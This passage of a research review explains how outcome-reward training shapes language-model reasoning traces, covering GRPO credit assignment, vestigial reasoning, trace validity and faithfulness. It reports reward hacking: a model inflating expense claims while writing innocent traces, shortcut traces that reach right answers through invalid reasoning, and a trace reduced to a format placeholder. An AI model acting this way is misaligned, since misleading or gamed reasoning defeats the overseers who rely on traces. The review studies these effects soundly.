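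They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper reports a 66% reduction, which is about the share of tokens that remained.

How much of a trace is redundant depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from hidden states partway through a trace. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the classifiers were often right near the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually. When the researchers stopped each trace as soon as a classifier was confident, the models wrote up to 80% less text on MMLU and up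 to 30% less on GPQA-Diamond, and accuracy hardly changed.

"Aha" moments and changes of direction occurred almost only in traces where the classifier's prediction shifted strongly, so they may reflect real uncertainty. However, Boppana and colleagues couldn't consistently match individual "aha" moments to individual shifts.

### Longer text or better text

If many steps are redundant, a longer trace isn't necessarily better. To separate length from content, Wang and Reid (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026) had 25 models answer the same questions many times. They then paired traces in which the same model followed the same plan, as judged by another language model, but one trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

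Longer traces made practically no difference to accuracy on math problems for 13 reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek's distilled models, lowering it by 0.5 percentage points. Five distilled DeepSeek models were 1.9 points more accurate with longer traces. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain on these problems, though some gained on the easier GSM8K. Where length helped, the longer traces that succeeded tended to contain more checking, while repetition and elaboration made no difference.

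Matching the plans is important because models write more when a problem is hard for them. Without this control, Qwen3-4B's longer traces were much less accurate, which could wrongly suggest that the extra text caused the errors.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had language models rewrite traces in a short and a wordy version with the same steps. They hid the numbers in both versions so that a model couldn't copy the answer. The wordy version typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many of the individual gains could be due to chance and accuracy fell on some tasks. The gain depended partly on which model had written the text, but the model whose text helped more also wrote more.

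With a harsher form of number removal, the gain roughly tripled. That makes sense, because "4 × 6 = 24" contains almost no information without its numbers, while a wordy version still mentions boxes, pens and a sale. The result shows that prose can carry useful content when the numbers are missing, but ordinary traces contain numbers.

Irrelevant text didn't provide the same benefit. Padding short solutions with fluent filler changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points across six models. Wordier solutions scored 2 to 25 points higher than padded ones of about the same length. According to the paper's abstract, filler recovered none of the enlarged gain, but the filler experiment left the numbers visible, so it doesn't test that claim directly. In the same set of experiments, replacing a correct step with a wrong one lowered every model's GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 20 points.

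Steps can be useful without explaining the reasoning in full sentences. Wang and Reid shortened 300-word traces to about 27 words without a detectable loss. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that reducing traces to numbers and symbols had little effect, which suggests that the intermediate results matter most.

Such results let the computation continue, but they don't show how the model obtained them. *State over Tokens* (2025) gives the example of a program that uses the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to reach 42. It could add 1 × 14, 1 × 5, 2 × 2, 5 × 1 and 14 × 1, or it could multiply 14 by 3, and the written values don't show which method it used.

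### Tasks that are too long to do without writing

These experiments suggest that a correct answer depends most on the content of the trace when the model can't do the task without writing. The cup experiment is the clearest test. Without written steps, the models that could track the cups scored 4.1% on lists of four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible orders. Qwen3-14B was almost always right when it wrote out the steps, even after 24 swaps. Without writing, larger models did much better than smaller ones only on lists of two swaps, where post-trained Qwen3 rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest.

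This may explain why Xin found that larger models depend more on their traces, while Lanham and colleagues usually found the opposite. On seven of their eight tasks, a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could answer many of those questions directly, but no model in the cup experiment could answer directly when the list was long. When Lanham and colleagues tested addition, traces changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was easier, which fits this explanation.

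The iGSM training results are consistent with this, since models trained on swapped traces solved short problems but failed on most long ones. The R1 results extend the pattern to a much larger model and to ordinary exam questions. They are less direct evidence, because Boppana and colleagues measured when the answer became predictable and didn't put errors into the steps. GPT-OSS-120B also showed a smaller contrast between easy and hard questions than R1.

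For the strongest current models, the condition has only been inferred. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 can answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes, so a problem that takes an expert days should be far too hard for it to solve without writing down intermediate results. Errors in those results should then matter unless the model notices them. But nobody has run the equivalent of the cup test on such a problem, where the correct intermediate results are usually unknown and there may be many routes to the answer.

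In the cup experiment, post-training hardly changed how much Qwen3 models of 4 billion parameters or more depended on the written order. But Xin ran these models with their reasoning mode switched off, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens in models that reason at length.

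## How a reward for the final answer spreads over the text before it

Developers train reasoning models with outcome reward, which is a reward for correct final answers. The model answers each question several times, a program checks only the final answers, and an update makes the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The update also changes the reasoning trace, because the trace is part of the response. The details of the method affect which traces become more common.

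### One score for every token

The standard method is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model, seen as something that chooses tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive a formula for it that, for outcome reward, comes to

∇J = E[(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- J is the average reward, which training tries to raise, and ∇J is the change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest.
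- E is an average over questions and sampled responses.
- R is the reward: 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.
- b is a baseline, usually the average reward on the question.
- π(oₜ | q, o₁…oₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token oₜ after the question q and the tokens it has already written. Its ∇ log is the change in the parameters that makes this token more likely.

The sum has one term for each token because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The score R − b is the same in every term. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0.75, each of its tokens gets +0.25, from the first word of the trace to the last digit of the answer. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) conclude that this kind of training treats a whole response as a single choice.

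Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, compares responses to the same question. It samples G of them and gives response i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G rewards. This score is the response's advantage. Training then maximizes the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ {min[rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ}

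- |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i.
- rᵢₜ is the updated model's probability for token t of that response, divided by the probability when the model wrote it.
- The clip function limits rᵢₜ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much in one update.
- Dᵢₜ measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. β is the weight of this penalty.

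Suppose a model gives four responses to the pen problem:

| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 16. | 16 | 0 | −1.73 |

The false "26" in the third trace gets the same credit as the correct steps above it, while the correct "24" in the fourth gets a penalty. These errors in assigning credit can average out over many samples if "24" leads to the right answer more often than "26" does. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero.

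### When valid traces win

Suppose that half of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 60% of the time. Out of 100 responses:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 valid traces | 45 | 5 | +0.15 |
| 50 invalid traces | 30 | 20 | −0.15 |

The average reward is 0.75, so a right answer scores +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. Of the 75 rewarded responses, 30 (40%) contain invalid reasoning, and training reinforces all of them. But invalid traces reach the right answer only 60% of the time, less often than valid ones. Their average score is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15, and training shifts probability from invalid traces to valid ones.

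If invalid traces succeed 95% of the time, perhaps because the model has found a shortcut, the average reward rises to 0.925. Valid traces then score 0.025 below that average and invalid ones 0.025 above it, so training favours the invalid ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general result. Let p be the share of valid traces, α their success rate and β the success rate of invalid ones (not the penalty weight above). For large groups, the expected advantages are

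valid: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  invalid: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the first example, (1 − p)(α − β) is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and dividing by σ = 0.43 gives 0.35. The theorem concludes that the share of valid traces keeps rising. It assumes that groups are large, that they contain both right and wrong answers, and above all that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this last assumption the "Logic Prior" and expect pretraining to provide it. They acknowledge that it can fail, in which case training may reinforce flawed reasoning, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement on new questions.

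The assumption can also stop being true during training. This is easier to see in a simplified procedure that keeps only the correct responses, retrains the model on them, and repeats. Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO is nearly equivalent to a version of this procedure that also makes wrong responses less likely. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with their version. The gap was larger on Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 71.4% with GRPO, 65.9% with their version, and 53.6% when it trained only on correct responses.

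If the retrained model reproduces the mix of traces it was trained on, each round in the first example multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid traces by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. After ten rounds, 98% of traces are valid.

Now suppose that the invalid traces are of two kinds. Ten of the 50 use a shortcut that always works, and the other 40 succeed half the time. Invalid traces still succeed 60% of the time overall, so the theorem's assumption holds at first, and the share of valid traces rises from 50% to 72% in four rounds. By then most of the invalid traces without the shortcut have gone, and those that remain succeed as often, on average, as valid traces. The valid share then falls as the shortcut keeps spreading, and is only 38% after 20 rounds. Training favours whatever succeeds more often than average, so a shortcut that beats valid reasoning can spread even if invalid traces as a group start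 out less successful. A real model might also get better at valid reasoning in the meantime, which would delay or prevent the reversal.

### Text that makes no difference

Many tokens have no effect on the reward. Suppose a model begins 30% of its traces with "Hmm" and is equally likely to be right with or without it. For this choice, ∇ log π raises the preference for "Hmm" by 0.7 units when the model writes it and lowers it by 0.3 units when it doesn't. If the average score is s in both cases, the expected change is

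0.3 × 0.7 × s − 0.7 × 0.3 × s = 0

Liu and colleagues prove the general form of this cancellation. It is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the method. The expected update for a useless token is zero, so the reward creates no pressure to remove it or keep it.

In practice, training uses small samples. Suppose four of eight responses begin with "Hmm" and four of the eight are right. By chance alone, at least three of the "Hmm" responses will be right in 24% of such groups, and training then makes "Hmm" more common. In another 24%, at most one will be right, and training makes it less common. Its frequency drifts, like that of a neutral gene in a small population, and "Hmm" may end up in nearly every trace or almost none.

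Wen and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces because training reinforced flaws in them. Drift could also explain the mixing, since switching languages doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph's forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* claims that many patterns in reasoning traces are leftovers from training. On this view, a pattern becomes common because it was correlated with reward, whether or not it helps the model now.

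The main evidence comes from an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who trained a model to decide on loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the model had learned to decide within a single forward pass and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format.

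The zero expected update supports part of this claim. Early in training, a model may need to write down the applicant's nationality to use it, and later learn to use it without writing it down. The written step then no longer affects the reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to drop it.

Training may not reinforce text merely because it correlates with reward. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, much as a randomized trial assigns treatments. If, after the same earlier text, responses with one token succeed more often than responses with another, the token must have made the difference, perhaps by changing what the model wrote next. Training on enough samples therefore doesn't directly reinforce a token that has no effect. But such a token can still become more common indirectly. If "Let me check" leads both to a useful check and to a polite phrase,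 reinforcing "Let me check" makes the polite phrase more common too. A useless phrase can also spread by chance, or because an update that helps on one kind of question changes the model's behaviour on others.

The loan results are ambiguous. The model broke the rule in at least 19% of cases without reasoning and in 0.5% with it. The difference may be due to the format, as Biddulph believes, or the reasoning text may still have helped. A commenter reports a clearer case, in which a model learned to inflate expense claims while writing innocent traces and kept inflating them even when the commenter deleted the trace.

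Another commenter asked about tasks too long for one forward pass, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph replied that a model might be able to do five steps per pass but write all 20 lines anyway. Some of the lines would then be vestigial, but the model would still need to write something every few steps.

### Penalties for length and for change

A length penalty discourages useless tokens. If each token lowers the reward by 0.001, the expected update makes a useless word less likely, and training keeps a 50-token check only if the check raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

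Actual penalties are more elaborate. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) adds this term to the reward of each correct response:

−a × (1 − e^(−aδ)) × (length − mean length) / std of length

Here a sets the strength of the penalty, δ is the number of correct responses in the group, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct responses. With a = 0.5 and four correct responses, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.43. With two correct responses it loses 0.32, so the penalty is milder on harder questions, which tend to have fewer correct responses.

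Biddulph advises against penalizing length. In the loan task, the model would probably end up writing nothing, and on harder tasks it might learn to pack its reasoning into fewer tokens that people can't read.

The penalty βDᵢₜ limits how far the model drifts from the reference model. If the reference model writes "Hmm" 30% of the time, the penalty pulls the trained model's frequency back towards 30%. This helps preserve habits from human text, whether or not they are useful. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out because a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however much the responses change.

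When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and only this penalty acts. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems it could never solve. Its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest this happened because short responses incur a smaller penalty. But a model that hasn't moved from its starting point incurs no penalty at any length, so this can't be the whole explanation.

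### Why responses get longer

GRPO's factor 1/|oᵢ| divides a response's advantage by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and it reinforces short right responses more than long ones. Liu and colleagues point to this factor as a possible cause of the steady growth in response length that DeepSeek reported during R1-Zero's training, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply.

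Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this length factor. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with both methods. Length rose along with reward in both cases, so the length factor explains only part of the growth. But length kept rising after the reward had levelled off only with GRPO, and Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter at similar accuracy. The researchers also found the same division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, an older method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when length grows and accuracy doesn't.

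Samineni and colleagues attribute the longer responses to the equal division of credit combined with the length factor. When they trained the same model on Countdown, its correct responses grew slightly longer and its wrong ones much longer. When they trained only on correct responses, both lengths stayed about the same. This fits their explanation, but training only on correct responses also left the model less accurate. It probably still got some easy problems wrong, and these tend to need less text, which could also have kept the average length of its wrong responses down.

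Dividing by length weakens the push on each token in a longer response, as Liu argues. Fatemi and colleagues object to part of this argument because a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so the total needn't shrink. That is true, but Liu's argument concerns each token rather than the total. They also propose a different mechanism, in which a wrong answer lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the marker that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. But the same update also makes the tokens leading up to that point less likely. Without the length factor, and if length had no effect on success, these effects would cancel on average, as they do for "Hmm".

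Fatemi and colleagues' experiment with PPO is stronger evidence. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each position, and it usually gives little credit to tokens far from the end. With a negative reward, the average loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/length. They trained a model on four problems that it always failed, with a constant reward of −0.5. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell, even though it had no successes to learn from.

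They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled R1 on eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Across four tests, its average response fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy went from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose on the one multiple-choice test and fell slightly on the three math tests. The model therefore had little need for more than half of the text it used to write.

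Responses can also grow longer because the extra text helps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers on the parity task with strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the pretraining examples showed every intermediate result, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the steps a quarter of the time, and answered correctly when they did. Otherwise they guessed. Long responses were therefore correct twice as often as short ones, and made up 40% of the correct responses. Once training with outcome reward began, the models soon wrote out the steps every time, and accuracy rose from chance to 100%.

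The researchers also prove, for a simpler model, that this works as long as worked examples aren't exponentially rare in the pretraining data. Their proof uses a reward that checks the whole chain, but most of their experiments that rewarded only the final answer gave the same result.

Responses may get shorter during training if the model doesn't need the text before the answer to do the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO, but grew without limit when training added a reward for good reasoning steps and no length penalty.

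### Length and difficulty

If a model wrote more because a problem needed more work, the length of its text should increase with difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with a model trained on A* traces of Wilson mazes, where the number of steps that A* needs measures difficulty exactly. On new Wilson mazes, the length of the model's traces roughly followed that of the correct ones. On an unfamiliar type of maze, the two lengths were unrelated. Valmeekam and colleagues give a correlation of 0.02 for such a case. On grids without walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems, and some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens.

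Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it needs. But their model was trained to copy traces, with no reward for the final answer, and its trace lengths on the empty grids mostly reflect its failure to solve them. The result is a good reason not to treat a long trace on an unfamiliar problem as a sign of effort, but it doesn't show that length is arbitrary on problems a model can solve.

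### When outcome reward teaches a model to work in steps

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask when a reward for the answer alone can teach a whole sequence of correct steps. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) describe a model that already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. For each skill they define

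ρ = P(success | the model uses it at this step) / P(success | it doesn't)

When the model trains on its successes, the expected push towards the skill is proportional to

P(uses it | success) × (1 − P(uses it)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The sign of the last factor determines whether training strengthens or weakens the skill. It is positive if the skill makes success more likely, negative if it makes success less likely and zero if it makes no difference. If we treat the choice between valid and invalid reasoning in the earlier example as a single step, ρ is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and training favours valid reasoning. With the shortcut, ρ is 0.9/0.95, which is below 1, so training favours invalid reasoning.

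If the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. An advantage is likely when each wrong step reduces the chance of success. If a model recovers from a wrong step half the time, choosing correctly at least doubles its chance of success. If it recovers 95% of the time, the guaranteed advantage is only about 5%, so training may do little to reduce mistakes that the model easily repairs.

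Some tasks give almost no signal. Suppose a model has to discover which of 20 bits count towards a sum and is told only whether the sum is odd or even. Any wrong selection of bits still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one bit helps only if the other 19 choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the chance of that is 1 in 524,288.

A correct step can even be harmful if the starting model is too poor to use it afterwards. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to append two digits. Appending 1, 1 is always right, while 2, 2 is right only if the prompt is 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability p at each step. It then succeeds with probability p if it starts with 1, and (1 − p)/2 if it starts with 2. For p below 1/3, starting with 2 succeeds more often, so training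 leads the model to write 2, 2 every time and be right only half the time. For p above 1/3, it learns the correct solution.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model sees the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Like the cup problem, this task probably requires written steps when the chains are long, but the reward is the same whether the model follows the chain straight to the end or moves back and forth along it first.

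A simplified one-layer transformer still provably learns to move straight along the chain, provided that it starts with a slight preference for moving forward and that enough training problems start near the end of a chain. It stops wandering because each extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain, whereas harmless extra text would persist. Training can therefore remove extra text without a length penalty if that text makes a wrong answer more likely.

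Without easy problems in training, the model's behaviour hardly changes even when training time grows exponentially with chain length. On a long chain, an untrained model almost always jumps to another chain at some point, and its chance of success is then one half. The reward therefore carries almost no information about whether any particular step was good.

The researchers found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the final answer and its format. On problems of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% after training only on problems of that difficulty and 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15. It still scored 91.6% when the mix stopped at difficulty 10, but training on very easy problems alone failed.

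## What outcome-reward training does to the text in practice

In theory, a reward for the final answer favours valid traces only if they lead to the right answer more often than the alternatives, and it does not preserve text that has no effect on the answer. In experiments, traces have sometimes improved and sometimes degraded. The result depends largely on whether the model needs its trace to get the answer, and on what its traces looked like before training.

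### Validity in the maze models

Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their maze models with GRPO, using 10,000 new mazes of the type each model had already been trained on. The table shows each model's accuracy on test mazes of that type and, in brackets, the percentage of its correct answers that came with a valid trace.

| Model | Before GRPO | Checkpoint 70 | Checkpoint 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
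| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% (97.1%) | 88.9% (97.9%) | 89.6% (98.2%) |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% (0%) | 93.4% (0%) | 99.5% (0%) |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% (81.1%) | 82.4% (65.3%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% (0%) | 96.9% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

All four models became more accurate. The models that had learned from swapped traces never produced a valid trace, so the reward had none to reinforce. For the other two models, nearly all correct answers on Wilson mazes still came with valid traces, but by the end of training most correct answers on random-wall mazes no longer did.

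This fall could have a harmless cause. If a model keeps its valid solutions and also starts to solve harder mazes with invalid traces, the percentage falls although the model has lost nothing. Multiplying the two figures for the random-wall model shows how far this explanation goes:

| Share of all responses | Before GRPO | Checkpoint 70 | Checkpoint 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path, valid trace | 45.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
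| Correct path, invalid trace | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |
| Wrong path | 43.8% | 17.6% | 10.9% |

It fits the first half of the training, when valid solutions became more common but invalid ones increased faster. In the second half, the share of valid solutions fell by 15 percentage points while accuracy rose by less than 7, so the model was now replacing valid traces with invalid ones.

Valid traces probably still had the higher success rate. Before GRPO, about 97% of this model's valid traces led to a correct path. If that rate held throughout training, invalid traces succeeded about 20% of the time at the start and 84% at the end. Wen and colleagues' theorem would then predict a growing share of valid traces, but it treats all invalid traces as one group. Some of them may succeed almost every time, like the shortcut in the earlier example. A trace with one harmless slip fails the check but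 can still lead to the right path, and the swapped models show that a network can find the path without using its trace. Once the path no longer depends on some detail of the trace, the reward doesn't penalize errors in that detail. Random changes are then far more likely to break a long valid trace than to repair an invalid one.

This explanation would also account for the Wilson model's results, though the study didn't test it. Before GRPO, only about 2% of that model's responses combined an invalid trace with a correct path, so there were few such traces for the reward to reinforce. On depth-first mazes, which the model had never trained on, trace validity among correct answers even rose from 87.4% to 92.9%.

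### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about pretrained models. They start from a dispute over pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses to a question is right. Yue and colleagues had found that outcome-reward training improves a model's first attempt, but that the base model (the model before this training) catches up with the trained model and even overtakes it when both get many attempts. They inferred that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

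A right answer among many attempts may be a lucky one, however. Answers in AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting the right number at least once. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. For G sampled responses, of which c are right,

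pass@K = 1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K responses drawn at random from the G responses are all wrong. For CoT-pass@K, c counts only the responses that are right and soundly reasoned. If 3 of 10 responses are right but only one of them has sound reasoning, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, while CoT-pass@2 is 1 − 36/45, or 20%.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version other researchers had trained with outcome reward on 17,000 math problems. The base model caught up on AIME problems in pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-pass@K at every K up to 1,024. This gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was less clear on two easier math tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

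A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, checking each trace several times, and the researchers inspected some of the cases where the two measures disagreed most. They concede that the trained model may only have learned to write traces in which this judge finds no errors. Their programming results don't depend on a judge, since running a program is a much stricter test than comparing numerical answers. In those results, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with outcome reward beat its predecessor on most versions of the test, even by ordinary pass@K.

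They also trained copies of the base model on the traces. The copies learned more from traces the model wrote late in its reward training than from early ones. This held even for traces the judge had rejected, so a trace with an identifiable error can still contain much useful work. A copy trained on the final model's traces came close to that model's accuracy.

### Why the two studies can both be right

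The studies measure different things. CoT-pass@1 is the share of all responses that are both correct and soundly reasoned, which corresponds to the first row of the second maze table. The value in that row rose from 45.6% to 53.8% by checkpoint 70, while validity among correct answers had already fallen to 65.3%. A researcher who stopped at that checkpoint could have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on the measure.

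The maze checker is also stricter. It rejects a trace for a single mistake, whereas a judge that reads prose looks for errors that matter to the argument. Qwen2.5-32B had learned from human text, in which bad steps tend to lead to bad answers, but the maze models had not. Also, few competition problems are easy enough to solve without writing down intermediate results.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, however, the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%. GRPO can't raise this share directly when every response in a group is correct, because their advantages are all zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues separately examined hard questions, which the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. On these, accuracy rose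 faster than the soundness of the reasoning behind correct answers.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

A trace can also be valid without the model using it. Yu and colleagues measured how outcome reward changes a model's dependence on its traces, and how far another model could follow them. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace off after each token and compares probabilities:

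CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is that probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 90% from then on. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 90% from the start, CIR is zero.

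Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is the test described earlier, which compares a second model's answers with and without the question. The second model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and replacing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same scores.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles such as rotating a matrix, counting bits and sorting words. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Tasks whose traces scored well at the start also tended to score well at the end, especially on SR.

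Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter version more often ended with a higher SR. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder the prompt uses to explain the required format. This short text still satisfied the instructions.

One explanation is that the model didn't need written steps for these tasks. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, answering immediately worked about as well as reasoning, with final accuracy 5 percentage points higher on average. On tasks where either score had ended high, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. The traces thus decayed mainly where the model could do without them, as the cup and exam experiments would suggest.

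CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But both scores also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

High scores don't guarantee valid reasoning either. The paper's example of an improved trace on MATH finds the area where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5. The geometry is wrong, since two of these corners lie outside the region, but a reader could follow the calculation to 4.5 and the model may well have relied on it. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces this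 trace as much as it would a correct one.

### Faithfulness

There is less evidence on whether outcome reward makes traces describe the real reasons for an answer. Chen and colleagues tested whether models mention a hint in the prompt when they have used it, and tracked this behaviour during training. Outcome reward at first raised the rate of mentions, which then levelled off.

Mentioning the hint may have become unnecessary once the model could use the hint without writing it down, as with the applicant's nationality in the loan experiment.

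The CIR results also bear on faithfulness. If a model's answer is already determined before the first word of the trace, a trace that presents the answer as the result of a calculation is misleading, even if every step is correct. A high CIR shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text may still leave out other influences, so a high CIR is weaker evidence for faithfulness than a low CIR is against it.

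### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

The best-known side effect of outcome reward is that traces become harder to read. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which trained without worked examples to imitate, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. Meanwhile, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model can preserve habits from human text, but it did little to preserve them here. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a penalty weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore slowed changes in wording but did not pull the model back to where it began.

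The developers kept the later model, R1, in one language by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. For an English question, a trace with 90 English words out of 100 gets a language reward of 0.9. If a correct answer is worth 1, switching languages for a tenth of the words increases the expected total reward only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

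The developers tested this reward on a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had distilled from R1. Without the reward, its traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the traces stayed in one language, and the model did about as well on math and slightly worse on programming. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a slight loss in performance that made the traces more readable. A small loss in one small model is weak evidence about how much larger models would lose, but it suggests that mixing languages wasn't essential to the model's ability.

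*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training proceeds, models that should reason in another language revert to the one that dominated their pretraining. Performance drops severely in languages for which little text exists. Chance would push different models toward different languages, so the consistent return to the dominant one suggests either that pretraining determines which language a model uses when the reward doesn't constrain it, or that models solve more problems in the language they were trained on most.

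### Strange words

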